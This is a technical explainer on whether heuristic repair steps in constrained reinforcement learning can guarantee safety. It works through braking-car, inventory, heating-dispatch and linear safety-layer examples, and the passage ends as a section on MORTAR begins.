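# Can heuristic repair steps guarantee safety constraints in constrained reinforcement learning?

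## What a repair step is and what it could guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds conditions that the agent must respect while it does this. For example, a robot arm must not strike a person, and a warehouse must not order more than its shelves can hold. One common way to impose such conditions is to leave the learning unchanged and add a repair step, a separate procedure that checks each action the agent proposes and, if the action looks unsafe, sends a different one to the environment. Much of its appeal is that an engineer can attach one to almost any agent. What a repair step can guarantee depends on the kind of guarantee in question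 and on how much has been proved about the procedure.

### States, policies and repairs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes late rewards count for less than early ones. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything else that affects what happens next. For a car approaching a wall, that means both distance and speed. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

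The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a), which is positive when something is wrong and zero otherwise, and a condition on that cost. There is no single agreed condition. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ones.

A repair step is a map g from a state s and a proposed action a to an executed action. It normally contains a safety check φ(s, a), which returns 1 for "verified safe" and 0 otherwise. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the possible maps into three families. To see how they differ, suppose the action is a steering angle between −10 and 10 degrees, and only angles between −4 and 4 pass the check in the present state. The policy proposes 7.

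Replacement discards the 7 and executes a safe action instead, either a fixed fallback such as 0 or a random draw from the safe range. Projection moves the proposal to the nearest safe value, which is 4. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses. With a short list of discrete actions, this means setting the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and scaling up the rest. For a continuous action, Krasowski and colleagues scale the whole range down to the safe range, so 7 becomes 2.8. This also changes a safe 3 to 1.2, whereas replacement and projection leave safe proposals as they are.

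### Four claims under one name

The word "guarantee" covers at least four claims in this literature, and a repair step can deliver one of them while missing the next.

The weakest guarantee concerns only the present action. In the action-constrained setting of *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025), the agent may select only from the actions feasible in its current state. For instance, a motor has a maximum torque. Projection provides this guarantee almost by definition. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) proves that if the allowed set is nonempty, closed and convex, then for any proposed action the nearest point exists and lies in the set. The same passage also bounds the immediate loss of payoff by a constant times the distance between the proposed and repaired actions, with the caveat that this bound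 covers only one stage because a repaired action may change the states that follow.

A much stronger claim is that no state is ever unsafe. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write this as Pr[s_t ∉ F for all t] = 1 in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, where F is the set of failure states. This is a state-wise constraint, which must hold at every time step, and Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "hard guarantee" for it. They also note that practitioners often weaken the specification to legal or passive safety, under which a collision that another road user makes unavoidable does not count against the agent.

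Another kind of guarantee bounds the probability of violation. The survey by Wachi and colleagues defines this bound over a whole episode, so the chance that any state in the episode is unsafe must stay below a threshold ξ. Applying the same bound to each step separately would be weaker, because small risks accumulate. If the steps were independent, a risk of one in a thousand at each step would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in a thousand steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) allows a robot's policy a small prescribed probability of collision per episode. It then proves that training keeps to this limit, up to a margin for estimation error, with probability at least 1 − Kδ over K policy updates. This second probability accounts for bad luck in the training data, and its guarantee weakens as the number of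 updates grows.

The last claim is that expected cost stays within a budget, E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations, partly because the cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward. It allows individual episodes to exceed the budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem where going left earns one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the damage. If every episode is limited to 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Damage then averages 5 units, but about a third of episodes exceed that and one in six has none.

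These claims are related, though mostly in one direction. If costs cannot be negative and the budget is zero, the budget claim becomes the claim that no state is ever unsafe. As Wachi and colleagues note, the chance of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps limits the chance of any violation in an episode to one per cent. But a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected cost, because a robot that rarely enters a forbidden zone may stay there for hundreds of steps when it does.

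### During training or only at deployment

Each claim also needs to specify whether it applies during training, after deployment, or both. Limits of the first kind usually have to hold in both phases, because a machine cannot deliver torque beyond its physical limit. For the other kinds, it depends on where the agent learns. If it learns only in simulation, a crashed car hurts nobody, so only the deployed policy needs the guarantee. If the agent learns on a real robot, or keeps learning after release, then whichever claim about danger the application requires must hold from the first step, when the policy is still close to random.

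Mestres and colleagues observe that the established algorithms for expected-cost constraints generally do not guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning; they aim for a good policy at the end. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, derives a high-probability guarantee that covers the whole learning process, under regularity conditions. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) bounds the expected cost during training, and the bound depends on the accuracy of a learned cost estimate. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the strict case, in which constraints must hold with probability one even during learning. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) proves that, during testing, every policy tried satisfies the constraint with probability at least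 1 − δ.

An advantage of repair steps is that a safety proof for one need not assume anything about the policy, so the same proof covers a randomly initialized policy and a fully trained one. But the proof applies to the policy and the repair step running together, and does not show that the policy is safe on its own.

### A car that passes the check and hits the wall

A car is 30 m from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that can reduce its speed by at most 5 m/s every second. The agent proposes to coast. A simple repair step predicts where the car will be in one second and accepts any action that leaves it short of the wall. Coasting would leave the car 10 m from the wall, so the repair step accepts it. But stopping from 20 m/s takes at least 40 m. One second later, the repair step will correctly reject every pedal position and have no safe action to substitute.

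This car could not have avoided the crash even before the check ran, because it needed 40 m to stop and had only 30 m. Immediate full braking would only have reduced the impact speed from about 17 m/s to 10 m/s. Starting the car at 50 m instead isolates the check's fault. Full braking would then stop the car with 10 m to spare, but the one-second check still accepts coasting because 30 m would remain. After that second of coasting, the car can no longer stop in time.

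Roboticists call such states inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, defines one as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes initial feasibility, where some action satisfies the constraint now, from endless feasibility, where this will remain true at every later step. Its example is a car that follows another too fast while its controller checks only the next time step.

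Looking further ahead helps, up to a point. A car 39 m from the wall at 20 m/s passes even a three-second check, since it covers only 37.5 m in that time under full braking, but it hits the wall in the fourth second. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran a planning controller on an emergency-braking task. With a short horizon, some cars crashed from states where a more cautious driver could have avoided the crash, and the number of such states shrank as the horizon grew.

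There is a better way than simulating ever longer futures. Under constant braking b, a car with speed v stops after v/b seconds, and its average speed over that time is v/2. The stopping distance is therefore v²/(2b), and the car can avoid the wall exactly when its distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b).

A car that meets this condition and brakes fully will keep meeting it until it stops. In t seconds of full braking, the car travels vt − ½bt², and its stopping distance falls by the same amount, from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b). The spare distance d − v²/(2b) therefore stays constant. The states with d ≥ v²/(2b) thus form an invariant safe set, meaning a set of safe states from each of which some action keeps the system inside the set.

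The one-line inequality is common in the field. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) applies it to a train that must stop before a given point, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) applies a version with relative speed in place of speed to a learned car-following controller.

A check built on the set must cover every state the car will pass through while it is committed to the proposed action. If the repair step runs once a second, a car at 20 m/s may coast only if it will still have 40 m left after that second, so it needs 60 m now. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) builds a controller this way and proves the design safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The controller admits a requested acceleration only if the minimal safe distance for a whole decision interval is available, and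 otherwise brakes at the maximum. For the car at 50 m, this check rejects coasting, so the car brakes and stops 10 m from the wall.

### The induction argument and its four conditions

The braking car is an instance of a general argument, which Krasowski and colleagues state as their Proposition 1. Suppose the check verifies an action, by returning 1, only if every state the action could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. If the system starts in a state with a verified action, then some sequence of verified actions keeps it safe until the episode ends.

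The proof is by induction. A verified action exists at the first step by assumption. If the system executes a verified action, then by the definition of the check, the next state is safe and also has a verified action.

The definition is circular because the check at one state refers to the check at the next, so something has to anchor it. Krasowski and colleagues describe using either an invariant safe set computed in advance or a predicted sequence of actions that ends in a terminal set known to be safe, such as the set of states in which the car stands still. They also allow the end of the episode to serve as an anchor, since the last state needs no successor. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a car 1 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s is an acceptable final state if the episode ends there.

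The proposition also concerns only whether a verified action exists. The guarantee holds in practice only if the repair step finds and executes one at every step. In total, all-time safety depends on four conditions.

1. The start is safe. The first state must lie in the invariant safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable: from any state outside the largest such set, no stationary policy stays safe forever with probability one. The car at 30 m fails here.
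2. The check is sound over all later steps. It may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one, and "unsafe" has to include actions that are harmless now and fatal in four seconds. The one-second check fails here.
3. A safe action can always be found. A repair step that tries random pedal positions until one passes, or a numerical solver that runs out of time, may come back with nothing although a safe action exists. One remedy that Krasowski and colleagues describe for planning-based projection is to keep the last verified plan and carry on with it.
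4. The model behind the check covers the real system. The inequality d ≥ v²/(2b) holds for brakes of strength b. If rain cuts them from 5 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 to 50 m, and a flawless proof about the dry road is worth nothing.

The last condition can hold even if the model is inaccurate. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, meaning that the outcomes it allows include everything the real system might do. It can be much cruder than reality as long as it leaves none of those outcomes out. The paper on train shields subtracts the largest possible disturbance F from the braking rate B and calculates the stopping distance from speed v as v²/(2(B − F)). *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) considers a vehicle whose braking strength is unknown but lies within a known range. A cautious controller has to start by assuming the weakest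 brakes in such a range, so it must drive more slowly. With 40 m of road, it can travel at about 18 m/s if the brakes might be as weak as 4 m/s², compared with 20 m/s if they are known to provide 5 m/s².

Mismatches can be small and easy to overlook. The simulated car of Yang and colleagues moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step. If it brakes at 10 m/s² from 10 m/s, adding up the steps gives a stopping distance of 5.5 m, while the continuous formula gives 5 m. The half-metre difference hardly matters in a tutorial, but it would matter for a check that accepts states right up to the boundary.

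The four conditions are sufficient for the strongest claim, that no state is ever unsafe. A system that breaks one of them may still never enter an unsafe state, through luck or because the agent learned to stay far from danger, but it no longer has a proof of safety. The weaker claims require less. For example, guaranteeing a limit on the current action requires only a correct description of the allowed set and a way to move the action into that set.

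### What exactly is heuristic

A heuristic is a rule that tends to work but has not been proven to always work. In a repair step, the search for a substitute, the check, or the fallback can be heuristic, and the harm to the safety guarantee depends heavily on which of them is.

A repair step can usually search heuristically without losing its safety guarantee. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026), from the neighbouring field of combinatorial optimisation, repairs candidate solutions that a language model has produced for routing and graph problems. Some of its operators are greedy; for certain graph problems, they add or remove vertices according to how many connections each one has. Every output is still feasible, because each operator satisfies a definition that requires feasible output for any input. A poor search therefore reduces only the quality of the solution. These problems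 also have no next time step, so a feasible answer is enough. In control, the search needs a verified action to fall back on when it finds nothing, and with one, a failed search reduces only the reward. Such a procedure is not heuristic repair in the strict sense, which is repair whose output nobody has proved to satisfy the constraint.

A repair step that relies on a heuristic check cannot guarantee safety. Overly cautious errors lose some reward, but a single wrong acceptance can put the system in a state from which neither search nor a fallback can recover it.

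Whether the fallback must be proved safe in advance depends on the check. Full braking, for example, is a good response to a wall ahead but may be unsafe with a lorry close behind. If the repair step uses the fallback without testing it, an unproved fallback undermines the guarantee as much as an unproved check does. But the check can test the fallback each time by simulating the proposed action followed by the fallback controller, and accepting the proposal only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe. If a later proposal fails, the fallback then takes over from a state in which it has already passed this test.

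Oh and colleagues tried both arrangements on a simulated car in two tasks, using a learned fallback policy that had no proof of safety. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead and required the car to nearly stop. It recorded no violations in either task over five random seeds. The other used a learned estimate of whether the situation was safe, with a threshold that the researchers had tuned. It recorded some violations, but fewer than the two baselines without a filter. The first result depends on the fourth condition, which is easy to meet in a simulator that the filter can run ahead of time.

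## Limits on a single action: inventory orders and energy dispatch

A simple repair guarantees that an action stays within a limit when the designer knows the limit exactly and it applies only to the current action. Suppose a policy orders 60, 50 and 40 units of three products from a factory that can make 100 units a week. The order is 50 units too large. Proportional scaling multiplies each quantity by 100/150, which gives 40, 33.3 and 26.7. Euclidean projection, which finds the closest allowed order by straight-line distance, subtracts 16.7 units from each product and gives 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3.

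Both results add up to 100, but they favour different products. Scaling cuts every order by a third, so the largest order loses the most units. Projection cuts the same number of units from each, so the smallest order loses the largest share, about 42 per cent. Projection can also cut a small order to zero. If the proposed orders are 100, 40 and 10, scaling gives 66.7, 26.7 and 6.7, while projection gives 80, 20 and 0.

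Neither rule considers what the products are worth. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (Helm, Doerr and colleagues, 2026) plans production for multi-stage supply networks, using a projection that gives each product a weight for how heavily it penalizes changes to that product. In the first example, doubling the weight of the first product relative to the other two changes the repaired order to 50, 30 and 20.

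### One shared limit or several

Scaling works well for a single shared limit, but Helm and colleagues argue that it does not carry over to limits that interact. Suppose the factory can still make 100 units in total, but only 20 of the first product. Scaling has to cut every order to a third to bring the first one from 60 down to 20. This gives 20, 16.7 and 13.3, and leaves half the factory's capacity unused. Projection gives 20, 45 and 35, which uses the full capacity.

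In that example, scaling is wasteful but gives a feasible order. It can fail when a limit is a minimum. If a contract requires at least 30 units of the third product, the common factor must be at least 0.75 to meet the contract and at most 0.67 to stay within the factory's limit, so no factor works. Projection gives a feasible order of 40, 30 and 30 units.

Fixing one limit after another does not solve the problem, because the designer cannot tell in advance which limits will constrain the final action. Proposed orders of 60, 40 and 30 break both the total limit of 100 and the cap of 20 on the first product. Cutting the first order to 20 brings the total to 90, which is within the shared limit. A repair that scaled all three orders first and capped afterwards would have cut the other two unnecessarily. In general, finding the limits that bind means solving an optimisation problem. Helm and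 colleagues use a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits.

Rounding orders to whole units can break a capacity limit. If three equal orders share a capacity of 50, each gets 16.7, and rounding to the nearest unit gives 17 each, or 51 in total. Rounding down is safe for limits on resources but wastes capacity. For example, orders of 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3 become 43, 33 and 23, one unit short of 100. Helm and colleagues round down, then go through the products once in order of priority and add a unit wherever the order stays feasible and gets no further from the proposal. When they replaced this step with plain rounding down, costs rose by up to 35.9 per cent.

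The guarantee assumes that any order smaller than a feasible order is also feasible, and that every reachable state has at least one feasible order. Ordering nothing is therefore always allowed, so the repair always has a feasible order available.

The second assumption can fail in an ordinary warehouse. Suppose it has 100 spaces, holds 80 units and has 30 more on the way. If nothing sells before the delivery arrives, even an order of zero leaves it 10 units over capacity. Every earlier order may have fit within the free space on the day it was placed, because the check ignored goods in transit.

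### Why projection always lands inside the limit

Let C be the set of allowed actions and a the proposed action. If C contains a point c, the nearest point to a can be no farther away than c, so the search needs to cover only the part of C within distance ‖a − c‖ of a. If C is also closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, this part is closed and bounded. A continuous function such as distance reaches its minimum on any such set, so C has a point nearest to a, which is feasible because it lies in C.

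If C is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the point of C nearest to a is unique. If two different points were equally near, their midpoint would also lie in C and would be nearer still. Without convexity, a nearest point still exists, but it may not be unique and may be hard to find. For example, if a generator must either stand idle or run at half power or more, a proposal of 25 per cent is equally close to 0 and 50 per cent. A plant with many such generators has many combinations to search.

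Feasibility does not limit what the repair costs. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, whose controller decides how much context, prompt detail and tool use a language model gets, gives the bound on lost payoff an exact form. If the payoff U changes by at most L per unit of change in the action, then the repaired action R(a) satisfies

U(R(a)) ≥ U(a) − L‖R(a) − a‖.

The nearest feasible action has the lowest worst-case bound on the loss, but another feasible action may lose less. Suppose the three products in the first example earn 1, 1 and 4 euros a unit, so that L is √18, or about 4.24. Projection moves the order a distance of 28.9, which gives a bound of 122 euros, and the actual loss is 100 euros. Scaling moves the order slightly farther, 29.2, but loses only 90 euros because it cuts the third product, which earns the most, by less.

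The bound covers only a single stage, which matters more than the size of L. If this week's repair cuts the third product by 16.7 units and the shop runs out next week, the bound does not include the lost sales. The proposition also takes the allowed set as given. The paper's set is a box of settings chosen from experiments, and the proof does not show that those settings are optimal or universally safe.

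### What "100% feasibility" rests on

A theorem in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* states that every repaired output is feasible with probability one. The paper's definition of a repair operator already requires feasible output, so the guarantee depends on showing that each of its seven operators for routing, graph and scheduling problems meets that definition.

For five of the seven, the argument is simple and convincing. A travelling-salesman tour must visit every city once, and the operator deletes repeated cities and inserts missing ones. Any order of the cities is a valid tour, so the repaired tour is always valid. The same reasoning works for a flow shop, where all machines process the jobs in one common order. In the orienteering problem, a route collects prizes within a distance budget, and the operator removes stops until the route fits. At worst the route stays at the depot,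 which is like ordering nothing in the inventory problem. The two graph problems also have a safe extreme. An independent set may not contain two connected vertices, so the operator removes vertices until none are connected, and an empty set always qualifies. A vertex cover must touch every edge, so the operator adds vertices until it does, and the set of all vertices always qualifies.

Vehicle routing is harder because each customer must appear on exactly one route and no route may exceed the vehicle's capacity. The operator repairs each route separately, inserts customers that no route serves, and splits overloaded routes. The paper's argument shows that every customer gets at least one visit and every load fits, provided no single customer's demand exceeds a vehicle's capacity, but it doesn't cover customers who appear on two routes. For example, the routes (A, B) and (B, C) miss no customer,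 neither route repeats one, and both loads may fit, but B gets two visits. The published pseudocode has no step that removes the extra visit. Taken literally, it adds more duplicates, because it applies the tour repair to each route, and that repair inserts every customer the route lacks.

Reported feasibility on the routing problem is 100 per cent with the repair layer and 85 per cent without it, so the code may do something that the pseudocode omits. But results on 100 test instances cannot replace the missing step in the argument.

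In job-shop scheduling, each job visits the machines in its own order, and a bad schedule can deadlock. Suppose job 1 needs machine A before machine B, and job 2 needs B before A. If A waits for job 2 while B waits for job 1, neither job can start. The operator prevents this by sorting every machine's queue according to one master order that respects each job's sequence. Each step then waits only for steps earlier in that order, so the schedule cannot deadlock. However, the operator builds the master order without looking at the proposed schedule, so it may rearrange a schedule that was already valid. This contradicts the paper's claim that the operator leaves feasible solutions unchanged, although the rearranged schedule is still feasible and only its quality suffers.

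### Heating a site with SafeFallback and GiveSafe

Energy dispatch, the decision of how much each generator should produce, repeats every few minutes, so it tests whether one-step feasibility is enough. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a site with a wind turbine, solar panels, a battery and four sources of heat. A gas boiler supplies up to 2 MW, a heat pump up to 1 MW, and a combined heat and power unit, which burns gas to make both heat and electricity, up to 1 MW of heat. A hot-water store holds 3.5 MWh and can take in or release 0.5 MW. The agent sets the controllable units every 15 minutes.

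Electricity always balances, because the simulation assumes a large enough grid connection. Heat has no outside network, so production must match demand:

|Q_boiler + Q_heat pump + Q_CHP + Q_store − Q_demand| ≤ Q_tol.

Ceusters and colleagues set the tolerance at 15 per cent of demand, which they acknowledge is relatively high. Limits on individual machines need no separate check, because the range of actions already falls within them.

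SafeFallback and GiveSafe are two proposed repairs for energy dispatch. SafeFallback checks whether the agent's proposed settings satisfy the inequality and, if they don't, executes a fallback policy an engineer wrote in advance. Under this policy, the boiler supplies everything if demand is below the combined unit's minimum of 0.5 MW. Otherwise the combined unit supplies as much as it can and the boiler covers the rest. GiveSafe has no fallback policy. It penalises the agent for each rejected proposal and has it propose again until a proposal passes.

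They compared both with an agent that had no repair step and with OptLayer, an existing projection method. The table shows averages over five runs, before training and after 15 simulated years of training. The score, where higher is better, combines energy costs and heat mismatch and is a percentage of the score of the trained agent without repair. Mismatch is a percentage of total demand.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
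|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.5 | 100.0 | 146.0 | 21.0 |
| OptLayer | 77.8 | 104.0 | 15.6 | 10.4 |
| SafeFallback | 94.6 | 102.9 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| GiveSafe | 82.8 | 98.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 |

The agent without repair never met the 15 per cent limit, even after training. SafeFallback performed almost as well at the start as that agent did after training, mainly because most early proposals failed the check and the engineer's rule ran the plant instead. Its mismatch then grew from 7.0 to 10.1 per cent as the agent learned to save money within the tolerance. An optimiser can be expected to use the slack it is given, so the tolerance has to be a level of mismatch the operator can accept.

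Ceusters and colleagues describe both methods as guaranteeing hard constraints, and regard staying below 15 per cent throughout training as proof. The results support a weaker claim, because the percentages describe total demand and do not show the worst single quarter of an hour. The check also depends on the accuracy of its model of the plant. Heat output depends on temperatures and other conditions that are hard to model, so the researchers trained a statistical model on historical data to predict each unit's output from its setting. Its average error was between 4 and 13 kW per heat source, but an average does not bound the largest error, and a sound check would need to subtract such a bound from the tolerance.

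OptLayer used a cruder model, with linear approximations of the plant. Its projection always produces an action within the modelled limit, but its untrained agent exceeded the real limit, with a mismatch of 15.6 per cent. When Ceusters and colleagues put simpler equations for the heat pump and the store into SafeFallback, its initial mismatch rose from 7.0 to 7.6 per cent. They suggest tightening the tolerance inside the check to compensate.

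Another way to handle an unreliable policy is to hand over control in unfamiliar states. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for power networks, switching to an optimisation-based controller when a measure of the policy's uncertainty crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold on held-out data so that the fallback covers a chosen fraction of the critical states there. This limits how many critical states the fallback misses in that data, but it does not prove that any particular action is safe.

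### When the fallback has nothing to offer

SafeFallback executes its fallback without checking it, so the guarantee holds only if the fallback satisfies the constraint in every state. The engineer's rule uses only the boiler and the combined unit, which together supply at most 3 MW. At a demand of 3.5 MW, the rule would set the boiler to 2.5 MW, which is more than it can deliver. A smaller problem occurs at a demand of 1.1 MW, where the rule sets the boiler to 0.1 MW, below its minimum of 0.2 MW. Leaving the boiler off would miss demand by about 9 per cent, which is probably within the tolerance.

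A home energy system tested in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) handles this more carefully. When a proposed action lies too far from the feasible set, the battery switches to a standard mode that stores and uses the home's own power. The safety layer then runs again to find the highest power the electric car may draw, because charging at the maximum could exceed the grid limit and trip the main circuit breaker.

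GiveSafe has a different weakness, which is that it may never find an action that passes its check. If a fraction p of random proposals passes, it needs 1/p attempts on average, and if none can pass, it loops forever. It can also loop forever when feasible actions exist, because a trained policy that always proposes the same action in the same state will repeat a rejected proposal unless random noise or further learning changes it.

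In the simulated plant, a feasible action was always likely to exist, because heating capacity far exceeded demand. The simulation also left out limits on how fast machines can change their output and how long they must run. In a plant with less spare capacity, meeting the limit could depend on how the hot-water store had been used earlier. Suppose the boiler, heat pump and combined unit supply 4 MW between them, and a charged store adds 0.5 MW. If demand will reach 4.4 MW for two hours in the evening and the tolerance is 5 per cent, the site needs at least 4.18 MW. An agent that drains the store in the afternoon to save gas can balance heat perfectly and pass every check until the evening, when it has only 4 MW and no feasible action. The original 15 per cent tolerance would require only 3.74 MW, so it also hides the problem.

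Postponing work has the same effect. Suppose the factory that can make 100 units a week must deliver 250 within three weeks. If it makes nothing in the first week, it respects the capacity limit, but it can then make only 200 of the 250 units in the remaining two weeks.

Both cases need a check on the state that each action leads to. The heating site must enter the evening with at least 0.36 MWh in the store, and the factory's outstanding work must never exceed 100 units for each week that remains. These conditions describe an invariant safe set, as the stopping distance does for the braking car. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* comes closer to such a check for small power grids with storage by adding a time-dependent constraint to the conventional ones and formally validating the controller. For the heating site, the check also needs a forecast,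 since 0.36 MWh is the right reserve only if evening demand peaks at 4.4 MW for two hours.

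## Repair based on a learned prediction of the next step

Exact projection onto a limit needs a formula for the allowed actions, which is often unavailable. A data centre operator may know that the temperature must stay below 25 °C but not how much a given change in cooling will affect it. A repair step can instead use a model of the effects of actions learned from data. The fourth condition for safety, that the model behind the check covers the real system, then depends on a statistical estimate.

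This approach goes back to *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which added a "safety layer" to the policy. The layer predicts the next value of each constrained quantity and corrects the action if the prediction is over the limit. The earlier OptLayer also projected actions, but an expert had to write its constraints by hand.

### The linear safety layer

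Let c̄(s) be the present value of a constrained quantity, such as temperature, and C its upper limit. Dalal and colleagues predict its next value as

c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)·a.

Each entry of the vector g(s) estimates how much one unit of the corresponding action component changes the quantity. A small neural network computes g from the state, so the predicted effect of cooling can differ between a hot room and a cold one. In any given state, however, the prediction is linear in the action. Each constraint has its own network, trained only on records of states, actions and next states to minimise the squared prediction error.

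The layer looks for the action nearest to the proposal μ that keeps every predicted value within its limit:

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Cᵢ for every constraint i.

If only one constraint affects the answer, the solution needs no solver. The allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to g, so the shortest way back to them runs along g. The corrected action is therefore a* = μ − λg for some number λ. Setting the predicted value equal to the limit gives

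c̄ + g·(μ − λg) = C, and so λ = (c̄ + g·μ − C) / (g·g).

If λ is negative, the proposal already satisfies the constraint, so the layer sets λ to zero. With several constraints, it calculates λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ.

Suppose the data centre is at 24 °C. One unit of computing load raises the next temperature by 2 degrees and one unit of cooling lowers it by 1, so g = (2, −1). The agent proposes a load of 1.5 and cooling of 0.5. The predicted temperature is 24 + 3 − 0.5 = 26.5 °C, which is 1.5 degrees above the limit. Since g·g = 5, λ is 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the layer changes the load to 0.9 and the cooling to 0.8. The new prediction is exactly 25 °C. The load changes twice as much as the cooling because it has twice the effect on temperature.

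### No violations in four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on simulated ball and spaceship tasks. In the one- and three-dimensional ball tasks, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a moving target inside a bounded region. In the spaceship tasks, the agent controls thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ends the episode.

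For each task, they first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained the prediction networks on them. Ten hidden neurons per network were enough. They also set the layer's limits inside the real ones, by 0.1 for a ball in a region of width 1 and by 0.05 for a spaceship in a corridor of width 1.

An evaluation episode followed each training episode. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation on any task with any of the ten random seeds. Without the layer, a significant share did. Penalising the agent for approaching the boundary did not eliminate violations at any of the six penalty distances tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because crashes kept ending the other agents' episodes before they found it.

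This is good evidence that the layer works when its assumptions roughly hold. But the count leaves out the random episodes used for pretraining, which ran until time expired or the object crossed a limit. Dalal and colleagues reply that a real plant could use a conservative limit and hand control to a backup policy when the system crosses it. That is reasonable, but something else must then keep the system safe while the layer's training data are collected. The ball tasks were also fairly forgiving, since the target always stayed at least 0.2 from the walls and a good policy had little reason to go near them.

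### How the linear layer can fail

The correction puts the action exactly on the predicted limit, so any underestimate of the next value causes a violation. If the true effects of load and cooling are 2.2 and −0.8, the corrected action in the data centre produces 25.34 °C. A safety margin offsets some error, but Dalal and colleagues prove no bound that would show how large the margin must be. The formula also does not account for the limits of the equipment. If cooling cannot exceed 0.7, the temperature reaches 25.1 °C even with a perfect model.

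Correcting one constraint at a time can fail in a corner. Suppose a ball is at (0.86, 0.85) in a square with walls at 1, and the layer's limit is 0.9 in both directions. The agent keeps proposing to move 0.12 right and 0.12 up. The first proposal exceeds the limits by 0.08 horizontally and 0.07 vertically. The layer corrects only the larger violation, so the ball moves to (0.90, 0.97). The next proposal exceeds the limits by 0.12 and 0.19, so the layer corrects only the vertical violation and the ball moves to (1.02, 0.90), through the wall. Solving for both constraints together at the first step would have given a safe move of (0.04, 0.05).

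Dalal and colleagues found that corners caused no problems in their own tasks. For other systems, they suggest using a general solver or learning a single model of the distance to the nearest wall. A solver still fails when no action satisfies all the constraints. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) extends the layer to several agents and handles this case with soft constraints, which allow violations but penalize them. The repair step then always returns an action, but that action may violate a constraint.

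Predicting only one step ahead creates the same problem as in the braking car, and the linear model adds another. If the action is zero, the model predicts that nothing will change. This is right for the ball, because the action is its velocity, but wrong for a car coasting towards a wall, which gets closer to it. If the simulator moves the car at the speed it had when the step began, as Yang and colleagues' does, braking has no effect on the next distance, so the correct g is zero and the formula for λ divides by zero.

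Dalal and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose actions have relatively short-term consequences, and rely on the margin to allow for inertia. The margin needed depends on speed. A spaceship that can brake at 1 unit per second squared can stop within a margin of 0.05 if it is travelling at up to 0.32 units per second. At twice that speed, it would need a margin of 0.2 on each side of the corridor, and the two margins would take up 40 per cent of the corridor's width.

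The last weakness is that Dalal and colleagues want the layer to learn from existing logs of real systems, which may contain few dangerous states. If an operator always turns cooling to full above 23 °C, the logs contain no example of weak cooling at 24 °C, so the network has to extrapolate its effect in the states where the layer matters most. Dalal and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their experiments by using random actions.

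An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal it either. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each pretraining episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked worse. They concluded that varied actions in the data matter more than a low prediction error.

### MORTAR and the score of a whole run

A more flexible predictor can avoid the linear assumption. In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train a neural network M(s, a) to predict how well a whole run will meet its specification. They write the specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Each run's score is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it does not.

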